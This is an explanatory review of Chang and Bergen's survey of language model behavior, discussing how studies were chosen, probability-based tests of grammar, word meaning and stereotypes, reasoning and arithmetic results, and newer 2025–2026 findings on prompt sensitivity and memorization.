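# Chang and Bergen's Survey of Language Model Behavior

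## What the survey covers and how its studies were chosen

*Language Model Behavior* (2024), by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, is a survey of more than 250 studies that tested English language models by giving them text and examining the output. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words from the text around or before them. Such networks are the core of ChatGPT and similar assistants. The survey appeared as a preprint in March 2023 and in the journal *Computational Linguistics* a year later. It mainly concludes that the models have basic abilities in grammar, meaning, world knowledge and reasoning, but that these depend heavily on the exact input. Rewording a question, or replacing a common verb with a rare one, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This is true even of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

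Chang and Bergen are both cognitive scientists. Bergen is a professor at UC San Diego and directs its Language and Cognition Lab. Chang was a doctoral student there when they wrote the survey and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where he works on how its Gemini models handle many languages. The last broad survey of this kind, from 2020, covered BERT, which Google released in 2018. Attention had since moved to much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which people used directly to write text and answer questions. Research on these models' behavior was growing too fast for anyone to follow, and the text they produced still surprised specialists.

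### How a language model produces probabilities

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "This is preposterous!" might become the six tokens "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!". Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. During training, the model learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token.

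The embeddings of the input then pass through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information between positions, so the numbers representing "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. A network built from such layers is called a Transformer. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

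Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the result with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33, while words such as "of" get very little. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the next round gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is the product of the two steps, 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a continuation of *n* tokens after a context *c*, the rule is:

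P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This lets researchers score any text, including text the model would rarely write. For example, they can test whether a model gives "the boy eats" a higher probability than "the boy eat" without waiting for it to generate either sentence. Linguists call two sentences that differ in one respect, like these, a minimal pair.

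The other way to test a model is to have it generate text. The result then also depends on how the program picks each token. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a random draw favors likely tokens, and some programs draw only from the few most probable ones. With random drawing, the same model can give different answers to the same question.

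Autoregressive models predict the next token from the preceding ones. GPT-3 and nearly all the systems the public uses today are autoregressive. Masked models, such as BERT, fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Given "The ___ walked", a masked model produces a probability for each token that could fill the gap. Masked models are usually much smaller, and researchers have mostly used them for tasks such as classifying text.

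Both kinds start with pre-training. The model processes a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens a little more probable. The models in the survey processed roughly 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens during pre-training. A model with no other training is called a base model, and it continues or completes text. Developers can then train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning serves a single task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. Post-training has the more general aim of making the model follow instructions, hold a conversation or reason at length. Common methods include instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are predicted to prefer.

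A user can also steer a model without changing its parameters. In few-shot prompting, the input contains a few worked examples of a task, and the model continues the pattern.

### How Chang and Bergen found the studies

Chang and Bergen started with 271 papers on the analysis of language models, including most of those cited in the 2020 survey of BERT. They then used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to collect every paper that cited at least one of the 271. Their last search, on 4 February 2023, brought the list to more than 15,000 papers. They narrowed these to about 1,500 by reading titles, then to about 400 by reading abstracts, and refined the boundaries of the topic as they went. The finished survey discusses more than 250 studies.

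Librarians call this forward citation searching, and it misses any relevant paper that cited none of the 271. Such papers are most likely to come from outside the field, for example from a psychologist who tested GPT-3 and cited other psychologists. The starting set also leaned toward research on BERT. Chang and Bergen checked the list informally and found that it already included most of the recent analysis papers they happened to come across.

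Medicine has stricter standards for this kind of work. *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, by Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues, presents the consensus of 27 specialists in search methods. They advise against relying on citation searching alone when the aim is to find everything, because most attempts to repeat published systematic reviews this way missed studies that the originals had included. They also suggest combining two citation indexes, since no index is complete, and considering another round of searching from any new papers found. Chang and Bergen used one index and describe one round. The guidance came out in 2024, too late for them to follow, and it is for reviews that inform medical treatment, where a missing trial can change the estimated effect of a drug.

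A closer comparison, from linguistics, is *The Grammar of Transformers*, in which Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) review research on what Transformer models learn about syntax. They combined a keyword search with citation searches starting from six earlier reviews, including Chang and Bergen's. They kept 337 of the 636 candidates and recorded why they excluded the rest. They class all six earlier reviews as largely narrative, meaning expert summaries without the explicit criteria and counts of a systematic review. Their 337 articles cover only syntax, but they include studies of model internals and of languages other than English, and run to July 2025.

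Chang and Bergen do not average results across studies, so a missed paper would seldom overturn what they report. It could more easily undermine their remarks about gaps in the research. For example, when they write that few behavioral studies examine how models combine words into phrases, the reader has to trust that their search would have found such studies.

### What they left out, and why

The survey covers only English. Chang and Bergen left comparisons between languages to other surveys because those comparisons raise their own problems, though they acknowledge that the field already pays too much attention to English. The restriction probably makes the models look better than they would across the world's languages. In data on 113 languages, Graichen and colleagues found that accuracy on syntax tests rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital language support,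 which has English at the top.

The survey also covers only standard Transformers, because most research used them. This excludes models that process images or speech, models specialized in computer code, and models that look things up in an external source. In 2023, it was unclear whether the findings would carry over to other designs. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) later tested part of this question in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a Transformer and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, from six random starting points each. From the 80th training step onward, the probabilities that the different models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher. The models were small, with at most 169 million parameters, and the training was short, but the result suggests that restricting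 the survey to Transformers made little difference to its findings, at least for word prediction.

A third restriction excluded the many studies of models fine-tuned for a specific task. Fine-tuned models often learn accidental patterns in the task's examples, such as a word that happens to appear with one label, and they can lose some of the grammar and word meaning they learned in pre-training. Their errors are therefore a poor guide to language models in general. Another reason for the restriction was that people were increasingly using models without task-specific tuning.

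The survey focuses on behavior, treating a model as a black box that takes in text and returns probabilities. Psycholinguists study people in a similar way, through their responses to carefully chosen sentences. Research on a network's internals, such as single neurons, appears only in the closing discussion.

One exception, noted in the footnotes, concerns GPT-3. The name covered a family of models that included base models, such as davinci, and instruction-tuned ones, such as text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Chang and Bergen flag studies that used a version trained with reinforcement learning, such as text-davinci-003, but a result they attribute simply to GPT-3 may come from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. They point out that instruction tuning still trains the model to predict tokens, which is a fair reason to include these results. Results from instruction-tuned versions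 are still not results about base models, so anyone who wants to rely on a particular GPT-3 finding has to look up the version in the original study.

### Reading the survey in 2026

The search ended in February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and many of the models under study were already old by then. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) examined a random sample of ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The typical gap between a model's release and the publication of the analysis was almost three years in that sample, and two years at another conference later that year.

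Because of this, Bowman warned that broad reviews tend to set the successes of the newest systems beside the weaknesses of an earlier generation. The difference between generations can be extreme. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, got 96% right. Chang and Bergen reduce the risk of confusion by stating whether a result comes from masked or autoregressive models, and often how large the models were. But their section headings are in the present tense and refer to language models in general, so a heading like "Language Models Struggle with Negation" is best read as a statement about models tested before early 2023.

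Those models were also small by today's standards. Most academic studies in the survey used models with at most 175 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-3. Jurafsky and Martin write that models now range from under a billion parameters to many trillions and are trained on up to tens of trillions of tokens. Models in the survey's period were typically pre-trained on passages of 500 to 2,000 tokens, while a large model can now take in hundreds of thousands of tokens at once.

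Post-training is a separate difference, and newer base models would not remove it. A base model answers a question only because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. It may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt did not make an answer the most likely continuation. Assistants in 2026 are trained extensively to respond to requests, so the second kind of failure should be much rarer. Results on base models are still relevant to these assistants, since every assistant starts as a base model, but findings about either kind of model do not automatically apply to the other.

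### Evidence without a verdict on understanding

Chang and Bergen wanted to replace anecdotes with results from controlled tests. In early 2023, anecdotes were encouraging both excitement about language models and dismissal of them. Chang and Bergen state that, as far as possible, they avoid taking a position on whether the models truly "understand" language. But in discussing synonyms and categories, they write that the results suggest models "understand basic word meanings". This is a small lapse, and the evidence for the claim is behavioral, namely that the models gave high probabilities to suitable words.

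A collection of tests has another limit, however one defines understanding. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that benchmarks, the field's standard tests, measure how well a model performs but rarely reveal a behavior that nobody was looking for. Their example is prompting. People found that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, would summarize an article if "TL;DR" came after it. They discovered this by looking at what the model wrote, and benchmark tests came later.

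## Evidence from the probabilities models give to words

Many of the controlled tests in the survey compare the probabilities a model gives to different words, without having the model generate text. Much of what Chang and Bergen report about grammar, word meaning, factual recall and stereotypes comes from these tests. Studies since early 2023 have confirmed some of their findings and disputed others.

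### How the tests work

One of the survey's examples is "The girl who had three dogs [play/plays] accordion". The verb has to agree with "girl", but the nearest noun is "dogs", so a model that relied only on neighboring words would tend toward "play". To test an autoregressive model, a researcher enters "The girl who had three dogs" and compares the probabilities of the two verbs as the next word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "plays" gets 0.006 and "play" gets 0.002. Both are small because many other words could come next, but "plays" is more likely, so the model passes this item. The researcher repeats this for many pairs. Guessing would get about half right, so a model that passed 870 of 1,000 pairs (also invented) would be doing much better than chance but still making errors.

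For a masked model, the researcher hides the verb and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two forms in that position. When two sentences differ in more than their next word, researchers compare the probabilities of the whole sentences. The best-known collection of such pairs is BLiMP. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes it as having 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns, generated by software and then checked by English speakers.

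Some linguists object to the comparison itself. They argue that people can judge a single sentence, so if probability reflected grammar, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that no such cut-off should exist because a sentence's probability depends on both its grammar and how often people would want to say such a thing. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", and people write about one moon far more often than several.

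In a well-matched pair, the two sentences carry the same message, and its probability cancels out. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small chance of a grammatical slip, and K the number of different slips a writer could make. Under the simplifying assumptions of Hu and colleagues, the probabilities are roughly:

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one slip) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

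The first divided by the second is K / ε, which no longer depends on the message. In their English tests, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B favored the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. How well the method works therefore depends on how closely the paired sentences match. "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself" make a poor pair because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

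Tests of factual knowledge more often use a blank. Researchers turn the fact that Dante was born in Florence into the sentence "Dante was born in ___" and check whether the model ranks "Florence" above the alternatives. If the alternatives include the model's whole vocabulary, a random guess is almost never right. A model can still succeed for the wrong reason, since "was born in" calls for a place name whoever the person is. One check is to remove "Dante" and compare the predictions. In masked models, the predictions with and without the name were highly correlated. When asked what an object is made of, these models predicted answers such as "wood" or "metal" regardless of the object.

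### Grammar is strong, except with rare words

Both autoregressive and masked models usually give the grammatical form the higher probability, for agreement and for less obvious rules. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the word "what" allows the verb to go without an object. If "that" replaces "what", the verb needs an object. Autoregressive models' probabilities follow this rule. Masked models learn most syntax within roughly the first 20% of pre-training, well before they stop learning facts. They also need surprisingly little text to learn syntax. Chang and Bergen cite a masked model with 8 million parameters, trained on 30 million words of speech addressed to children, that came close to standard models with over ten times the parameters and a thousand times the data.

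Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, found that BERT made far more errors on rare verbs. They pre-trained the model themselves on Wikipedia so that they could count how often each word appeared in its training data. BERT chose the wrong verb form in 3.2% of natural sentences. In grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", where only the subject shows which form is right, the error rate rose to 16.8% overall and to more than 30% for infrequent verbs. Errors were also more common when the wrong form was much more frequent than the right one. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, occurred 102 times as often as "combats". BERT chose the wrong form 62.5% of the time when that form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and 2.2% of the time when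 the right form was at least 16 times as common.

Wei and colleagues also tested BERT on subjects and verbs that had never appeared in the same sentence in the training text, to check whether it had only memorized which verbs go with which nouns. On the meaningless sentences, its error rate was 17.6% for these pairs and 15.6% for familiar ones. Memorization alone would have produced a 50% error rate on the unseen pairs. The researchers conclude that BERT applies a general agreement rule. It makes errors when it has not learned whether a rare verb form is singular or plural, or when a much more common form outweighs the rule.

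Models also make more agreement errors as the distance between subject and verb grows, particularly across nested clauses. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen argued that comparing these results with people's was unfair, because human subjects usually see some examples before the test starts and the models had seen none. With just two examples in the input, large autoregressive models lost much less accuracy on these sentences. Two examples could hardly teach English grammar, so the models probably had most of the ability already, and their low scores without examples were poor evidence that they had not learned how nesting works.

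Newer results are similarly mixed. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a test of Quebec French with 1,761 pairs, models mastered frequent, regular rules but struggled with long-distance dependencies. Larger models did better, with diminishing gains, and instruction tuning sometimes lowered scores. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items, words like "any" that normally need a negation or something similar nearby. In six languages from Icelandic to Urdu, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma scored between 94% and 98%. EuroLLM, with 9 billion parameters, scored 6% on the Icelandic pairs, so it consistently favored the wrong sentence, though there were only 47 pairs. Small models trained on about a gigabyte of text in a single language scored between 87% and 96%, which fits the older finding that models need little data to learn syntax.

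High scores on the newest tests call for some caution, because researchers now sometimes use language models to check the sentence pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared such checks with human judgments in three collections of pairs. The checking models missed most of the pairs that people rejected. The pairs they flagged tended to be ones that other models got wrong, so removing them raises models' scores.

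### Asking the model directly

A simpler method is to ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Several researchers had done this with GPT-3 or ChatGPT, received poor answers and drawn sweeping conclusions about what such models lack. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods. In one version, the researcher gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and reads off the probabilities of "is" and "are". In the other, the researcher quotes those words and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. The second task requires the same grammar, plus the ability to understand a question about language and report an answer.

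Across six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, probabilities nearly always gave equal or better accuracy than direct questions. Direct questions worked better when they showed both sentences of a pair than when they asked about one sentence alone. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a direct question is not firm evidence that a model lacks the relevant grammatical knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the related argument that a test's extra demands can hide a smaller model's abilities.

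The advantage of probability comparisons over questions has since reversed for large models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Those below 70 billion did better on probability comparisons, and those at or above 70 billion did better on questions. Accuracy was high with both methods, but they often disagreed about which items a model got right. Their agreement was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

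Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of a model that differs only in its random starting point. The answers predicted both about equally well, so there was no sign that the model drew on its own probabilities when it answered. Asking a model questions and measuring its probabilities seem to capture partly different things, so a study that uses one method cannot simply replace a study that uses the other.

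This matters more each year because most companies do not let researchers see their best models' probabilities. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of a chosen token in one of its GPT-3.5 models. Recent minimal-pair results therefore come almost entirely from open models, and researchers studying the leading commercial systems usually have to rely on the text the models produce.

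### Word meaning and negation

Models handle common word meanings well. Given "A robin is a ___", masked models tend to predict "bird", though they are less reliable with plurals and rare words. Models also give high probabilities to synonyms and to members of the same category, such as "sparrow" in place of "robin". Some models are sensitive to how a verb affects whom a pronoun refers to. In "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", "she" is Sally, but if "feared" replaces "frightened", "she" is Mary. An autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to pronouns that fit this pattern. Smaller models did so in some studies but not in others.

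Models had more trouble with negation. Given "A robin is not a ___", masked models often still predicted "bird". This is surprising because they did well with polarity items such as "any". A model may have learned that "any" tends to follow "not" without learning to adjust its other predictions to what "not" means. More training on sentences with negation helped, which suggests that ordinary text contains too few useful examples.

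James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that, among models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, larger ones did worse after the word "few". Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, describes the test and disputes what it shows. The sentences came from an experiment on brain responses and combined 120 phrases such as "postmen carry" with different quantifiers and endings. After "Most postmen carry", a model passed if it gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil". After "Few postmen carry", it passed if it gave "oil" the higher probability.

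Gupta removed the quantifiers and got almost the same curves. Larger models gave "mail" a higher probability after "postmen carry", and this outweighed any effect of "few". The choice of "oil" was also arbitrary, since postmen don't typically carry fish either. As an alternative, Gupta kept the final word fixed and changed the quantifier, testing whether models gave "mail" a lower probability after "few" than after "most". Larger models did better on this test, but the best score was only about 61%, against 50% for guessing. When Gupta compared "most" with no quantifier, larger models again did worse.

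Gupta argues convincingly that the original scores do not show that larger models understand "few" less well, but 61% is still weak for a word that reverses the sense of a sentence. People may not be a much better standard, because their immediate brain responses also favor the typical word after "few", even though they understand the sentence when they have time to think about it. Some declines with size on other tests have since reversed in still larger models, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting how today's systems behave. On the newer test *QFrBLiMP*, however, models still consistently failed items that depended on word meaning.

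### Facts, inferences and common sense

Models could fill in blanks about a wide range of facts, including birthplaces, products and the genres of books. Their accuracy depended heavily on how often a fact appeared in the pre-training text. Larger models answered factual questions better, but Chang and Bergen report that most of the gain was on popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. Rewording the sentence around the blank, adding a stray word or even changing the punctuation could change the answer. For example, masked models often completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk".

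A model that knows birds can fly might be expected to work out that robins can. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested whether this happens while BERT is learning. They stopped its pre-training at 20 points, slipped statements such as "A bird can fly" into one batch of text, and let the model update its parameters once. They then measured the change in its probability for "A robin can fly":

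change = log P(after the update) − log P(before the update)

As a control, Porada and colleagues measured the change for a property that belongs to a different category of animal. By the end of pre-training, the update raised the probability of "A robin can fly" no more than that of the control. For much of pre-training, it raised the probability of "A robin is a fish" more than that of "A robin is a bird". Teaching the model that a robin is a bird did not help as expected either. Because the experiment tested a single update, it could miss inferences that build up over many repetitions. Still, if BERT were learning to reason from category to member, the effect should have grown during training, and they found no growth.

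Fully trained models can make the same inference when the prompt states the fact. Given "A wug is a bird. Therefore, a wug can ___", they tend to predict "fly", though "wug" is an invented word. Irrelevant sentences nearby can disrupt this inference. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found a similar contrast with simple syllogisms. Fine-tuning a model on the premises gave results somewhat better than chance, while putting the premises in the prompt gave much better results. The fine-tuned model's limited success may partly come from association, since a model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could favor "All X include Z" without using logic. Letting a model draw inferences in the prompt and adding them to the training data improved what it learned.

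Tests of common sense have another weakness. In a multiple-choice test, one answer may simply be more probable English than the others. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, checked this by hiding the question. One item says that Tracy took some students on a field trip and paid for everyone, then offers "giving", "selfish" and "very generous" as descriptions of Tracy. The researchers computed the average log probability per token of each answer, with and without the story. These were the results for Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters:

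| Test | Random guessing | Answers only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a story continues) | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |

Including the question raised Gopher's score on PIQA by only about 7 points. WinoGrande is more informative, because Gopher scored close to chance without the question and 20 points higher with it. Scores without the question also rose with model size on HellaSwag and PIQA, so part of the apparent progress in common sense was progress in spotting likely answers. Hoffmann and colleagues found that choices unrelated to common sense, such as the prompt's format and the scoring formula, could shift results by up to 19%.

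### Stereotypes

The same methods can show which descriptions a model associates with which people. In one kind of test, the blank is a pronoun, as in "___ is lazy", and researchers compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" after correcting for how often the model predicts each pronoun overall. Masked models gave relatively higher probabilities to male pronouns with words about careers and science, and to female pronouns with words about family and art. In tests that named an occupation, the predicted pronouns correlated with the actual shares of men and women in that job.

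Whether that correlation counts as bias depends on the standard used. A model that assigns a higher probability to a nurse being a woman matches the labor statistics but will be wrong about many individual nurses. The measurements are also unstable. Paraphrasing a sentence or changing its punctuation altered the results, and autoregressive models showed more occupational bias in short template sentences than in natural ones from Wikipedia. Some studies found more gender bias in larger models, while others found no consistent trend.

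In *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) combined identity words with openings such as "The asexual is very good at ___" and took the most probable ending from each of five masked models. An automatic classifier checked whether each completed sentence attacked someone for their identity, and on average it flagged 13% of the sentences. The survey also reports the highest figure for any identity word, which was 87% for "demisexual" in the larger version of BERT.

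That 87% corresponds to 13 out of 15 sentences. When Nozza and colleagues read the 13, they found that four were positive or neutral, which would lower the figure to 60%. The classifier seemed to react to some identity words on their own. A second measure, which counted endings that appear in a dictionary of hurtful words, gave an average of 7%. This measure is also flawed, since the dictionary lists "homosexual" as hurtful. By the same measure, BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, had a rate of 11% with the LGBTQIA+ terms, compared with 3% in an earlier test with male and female terms.

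All five models were small masked models without post-training, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would write something similar. Chang and Bergen also cite work in which separately pre-trained copies of a masked model performed about equally well on ordinary tasks but differed in how strongly they favored stereotypes, especially about particular groups.

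## Evidence from the answers and texts models write

Probability comparisons don't measure the text a model writes, which is what most users see. When researchers score that text instead, the result also depends on the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the method for picking each token.

Chang and Bergen cite a study in which autoregressive models did well on standard tasks even when the worked examples in the prompt had wrong answers. The examples helped mainly by showing the models which answers were possible and what format to use. As with the agreement tests, low scores without examples may therefore understate a model's ability.

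The method of picking tokens matters too. Random drawing produces less repetitive text than beam search, in which the program follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable, but it also produces less factual text. With random drawing, a single try can also mislead. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly on 90% of tries. Over four independent tries:

P(at least one right answer) = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 99.99%

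P(four right answers) = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The first figure suggests that the model can answer the question, and the second that nobody should rely on it to.

### Implied meaning and mental states

Chang and Bergen report that GPT-3 could answer direct questions about what the characters in a story knew and wanted, and could explain their actions. It could also handle questions about deceit, irony and humor, while models with around 100 million parameters could not. Trott and colleagues (2023) instead used a fill-in-the-blank task about mental states, such as whether a character knows where an object is. GPT-3 scored well above chance but below people.

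Models did much worse with implied answers. If someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and the reply is "I have to work", the reply implies no. Ruis and colleagues (2022) had models decide whether replies like this meant yes or no. Both masked and autoregressive models scored only slightly above chance and far below people, and larger models did not do substantially better. In another study, GPT-3 performed at chance when inferring that a person who "stopped eating meat" once ate it, and that "some brothers" usually means not all of them.

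These results are compatible, because a story often states the facts that determine what a character knows. GPT-3 also answered questions about a passage better when the passage gave the answer explicitly. A reader has to consider why a speaker chose the words "I have to work" to interpret them as a refusal. The format may also have affected the results, as it did when researchers asked models about grammar.

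Models had mixed results with figurative language. GPT-3 wrote analogies about as good as people's when the prompt was open-ended, but models did much worse at completing abstract or unconventional analogies.

### Reasoning and arithmetic

When a model writes out intermediate steps, they become part of its input, so it can use them when it produces the answer. Chang and Bergen report that models with more than 100 billion parameters produced valid reasoning when the prompt simply included "Let's think step by step". With worked examples in the prompt, models with 8 billion parameters could solve some word problems and logic puzzles, though in other studies only models with at least 20 billion parameters did better than chance.

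GPT-3 still reasoned step by step when the worked examples contained bad logic, as long as the examples were relevant and their steps came in a sensible order. The examples seem to have prompted GPT-3 to use an ability it already had. But step-by-step prompts also made GPT-3 more likely to give stereotyped answers about people.

Models usually produced valid reasoning steps but had trouble when several valid next steps were available. Given a description of some toy blocks and a goal, models wrote a working plan less than 5% of the time. Larger models knew more facts but were hardly better at combining them to answer questions such as "Who lived longer, George Washington or Julius Caesar?" Models also favored believable conclusions over logically correct ones, as people do.

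GPT-3 could add and subtract numbers of two or three digits. It did poorly with most larger numbers, though it could add 12345678 and 87654321, probably because such numbers are common in text. One cause of the errors is that splitting numbers into tokens can hide the place value of each digit. For example, 937523 may become "93", "752" and "3". In word problems, small changes in wording affected the answers, even when the correct solution stayed the same, and irrelevant details lowered GPT-3's scores. It did better in gambling tasks, where its choices were better than chance and sometimes better than people's. On problems from mathematics competitions, autoregressive models got less than 10% right, even after fine-tuning.

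That last result is now far out of date. In July 2026, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of the 42 points a year earlier, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports in *Наздогнав людей* that companies had to submit solutions by a deadline and received the problems only after the human contestants had finished. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help during the test. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42.

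Systems at this level have had extensive post-training, much of it in reasoning at length, while the survey's models had little or none. After the Olympiad result, the survey's picture of what language models can do no longer holds, but its measurements still describe base models of that period. The competition figure dates from 2021, when models were also smaller and had processed less text, and they still did poorly after the fine-tuning of the time. The Olympiad did not retest block planning or word problems with irrelevant details. Even so, success rates of 5% or 10% are not useful estimates of how well current systems reason.

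### Sensitivity to wording in 2026

A system could solve Olympiad problems and still fail when someone rephrases an easy question. This kind of sensitivity was the survey's main finding. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models for something similar. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them.

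The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. On the strictest measure, which requires a model to be right across repeated tries and across all the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further, and the lowest score among 12 representative models was 18.6%.

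The best models' errors clustered in particular questions. If passing a family takes four right answers to each of its four variants, a model with 97% accuracy and random errors would pass about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher. This clustering fits the survey's finding that success depends on the exact input.

However, most of those errors had little to do with wording, since visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The main types of error were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Letting models reason for longer helped far more on text than on images. The survey excluded models that process images, so most of the remaining gap concerns an ability it never covered. The benchmark also exaggerates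 how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt better. The researchers tested 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions in 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of examples. They calculated how reliably a single set-up identifies the questions that are hard for a given model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.65 across the models, including those with 7 billion parameters. Some models had good overall accuracy but got different questions right in different set-ups. A researcher who used only one prompt could therefore report an accurate average and still be wrong about which questions a model can answer.

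The largest systems now do about as well as people on at least one text-only test of trick questions. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%, but the difference means little with so few people. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested. So the survey's main finding still holds for small models, but much more weakly for the best ones.

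### Copied and offensive text

Language models copy some of their text word for word from their training data. Chang and Bergen cite a study in which models with about 1.5 billion parameters wrote without a prompt, and between 1% and 5% of their tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the pre-training text exactly. Larger models copied more, and passages that occurred often in the training text were more likely to reappear. Removing duplicates from that text reduced copying by up to a factor of ten and also made the models better at predicting text in general.

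An average of a few percent can hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that most models had memorized little of most books. But Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and *1984*. Both books are famous, so passages from them probably appear many times online, which fits the older finding about repetition.

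Apart from such passages, models mostly write new text. In one comparison, longer word sequences were more often novel in model-written text than in human writing, although short ones were more often common phrases. Models also sometimes wrote phone numbers or email addresses, but most were random or fake and did not belong to an identifiable person.

Models wrote offensive text even when the prompt was harmless or absent. Autoregressive models often produced some within 25 samples, but this can happen even if a model seldom writes anything offensive. If, hypothetically, 5% of a model's texts were offensive, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. Larger models wrote toxic text about as often as smaller ones, probably because both had learned from web pages containing plenty of it.

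Even after being tuned for dialogue, some models gave offensive responses to neutral political prompts 30% of the time. But companies often fine-tune their models on text chosen for safety, so neither result is a good estimate of how a current assistant behaves.

### False statements and guessing

Language models sometimes affirm common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. Chang and Bergen report that larger models were more likely to affirm such misconceptions in some studies but not in others. Larger models were also more likely to present a conspiracy theory as fact when the prompt raised the subject, and to repeat political views from the prompt.

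GPT-3's advice on situations people had described on Reddit was worse than human advice 95% of the time. But people rated its tweets about vaccines, climate change and other topics as true more often than tweets by humans, whether or not the tweets were accurate.

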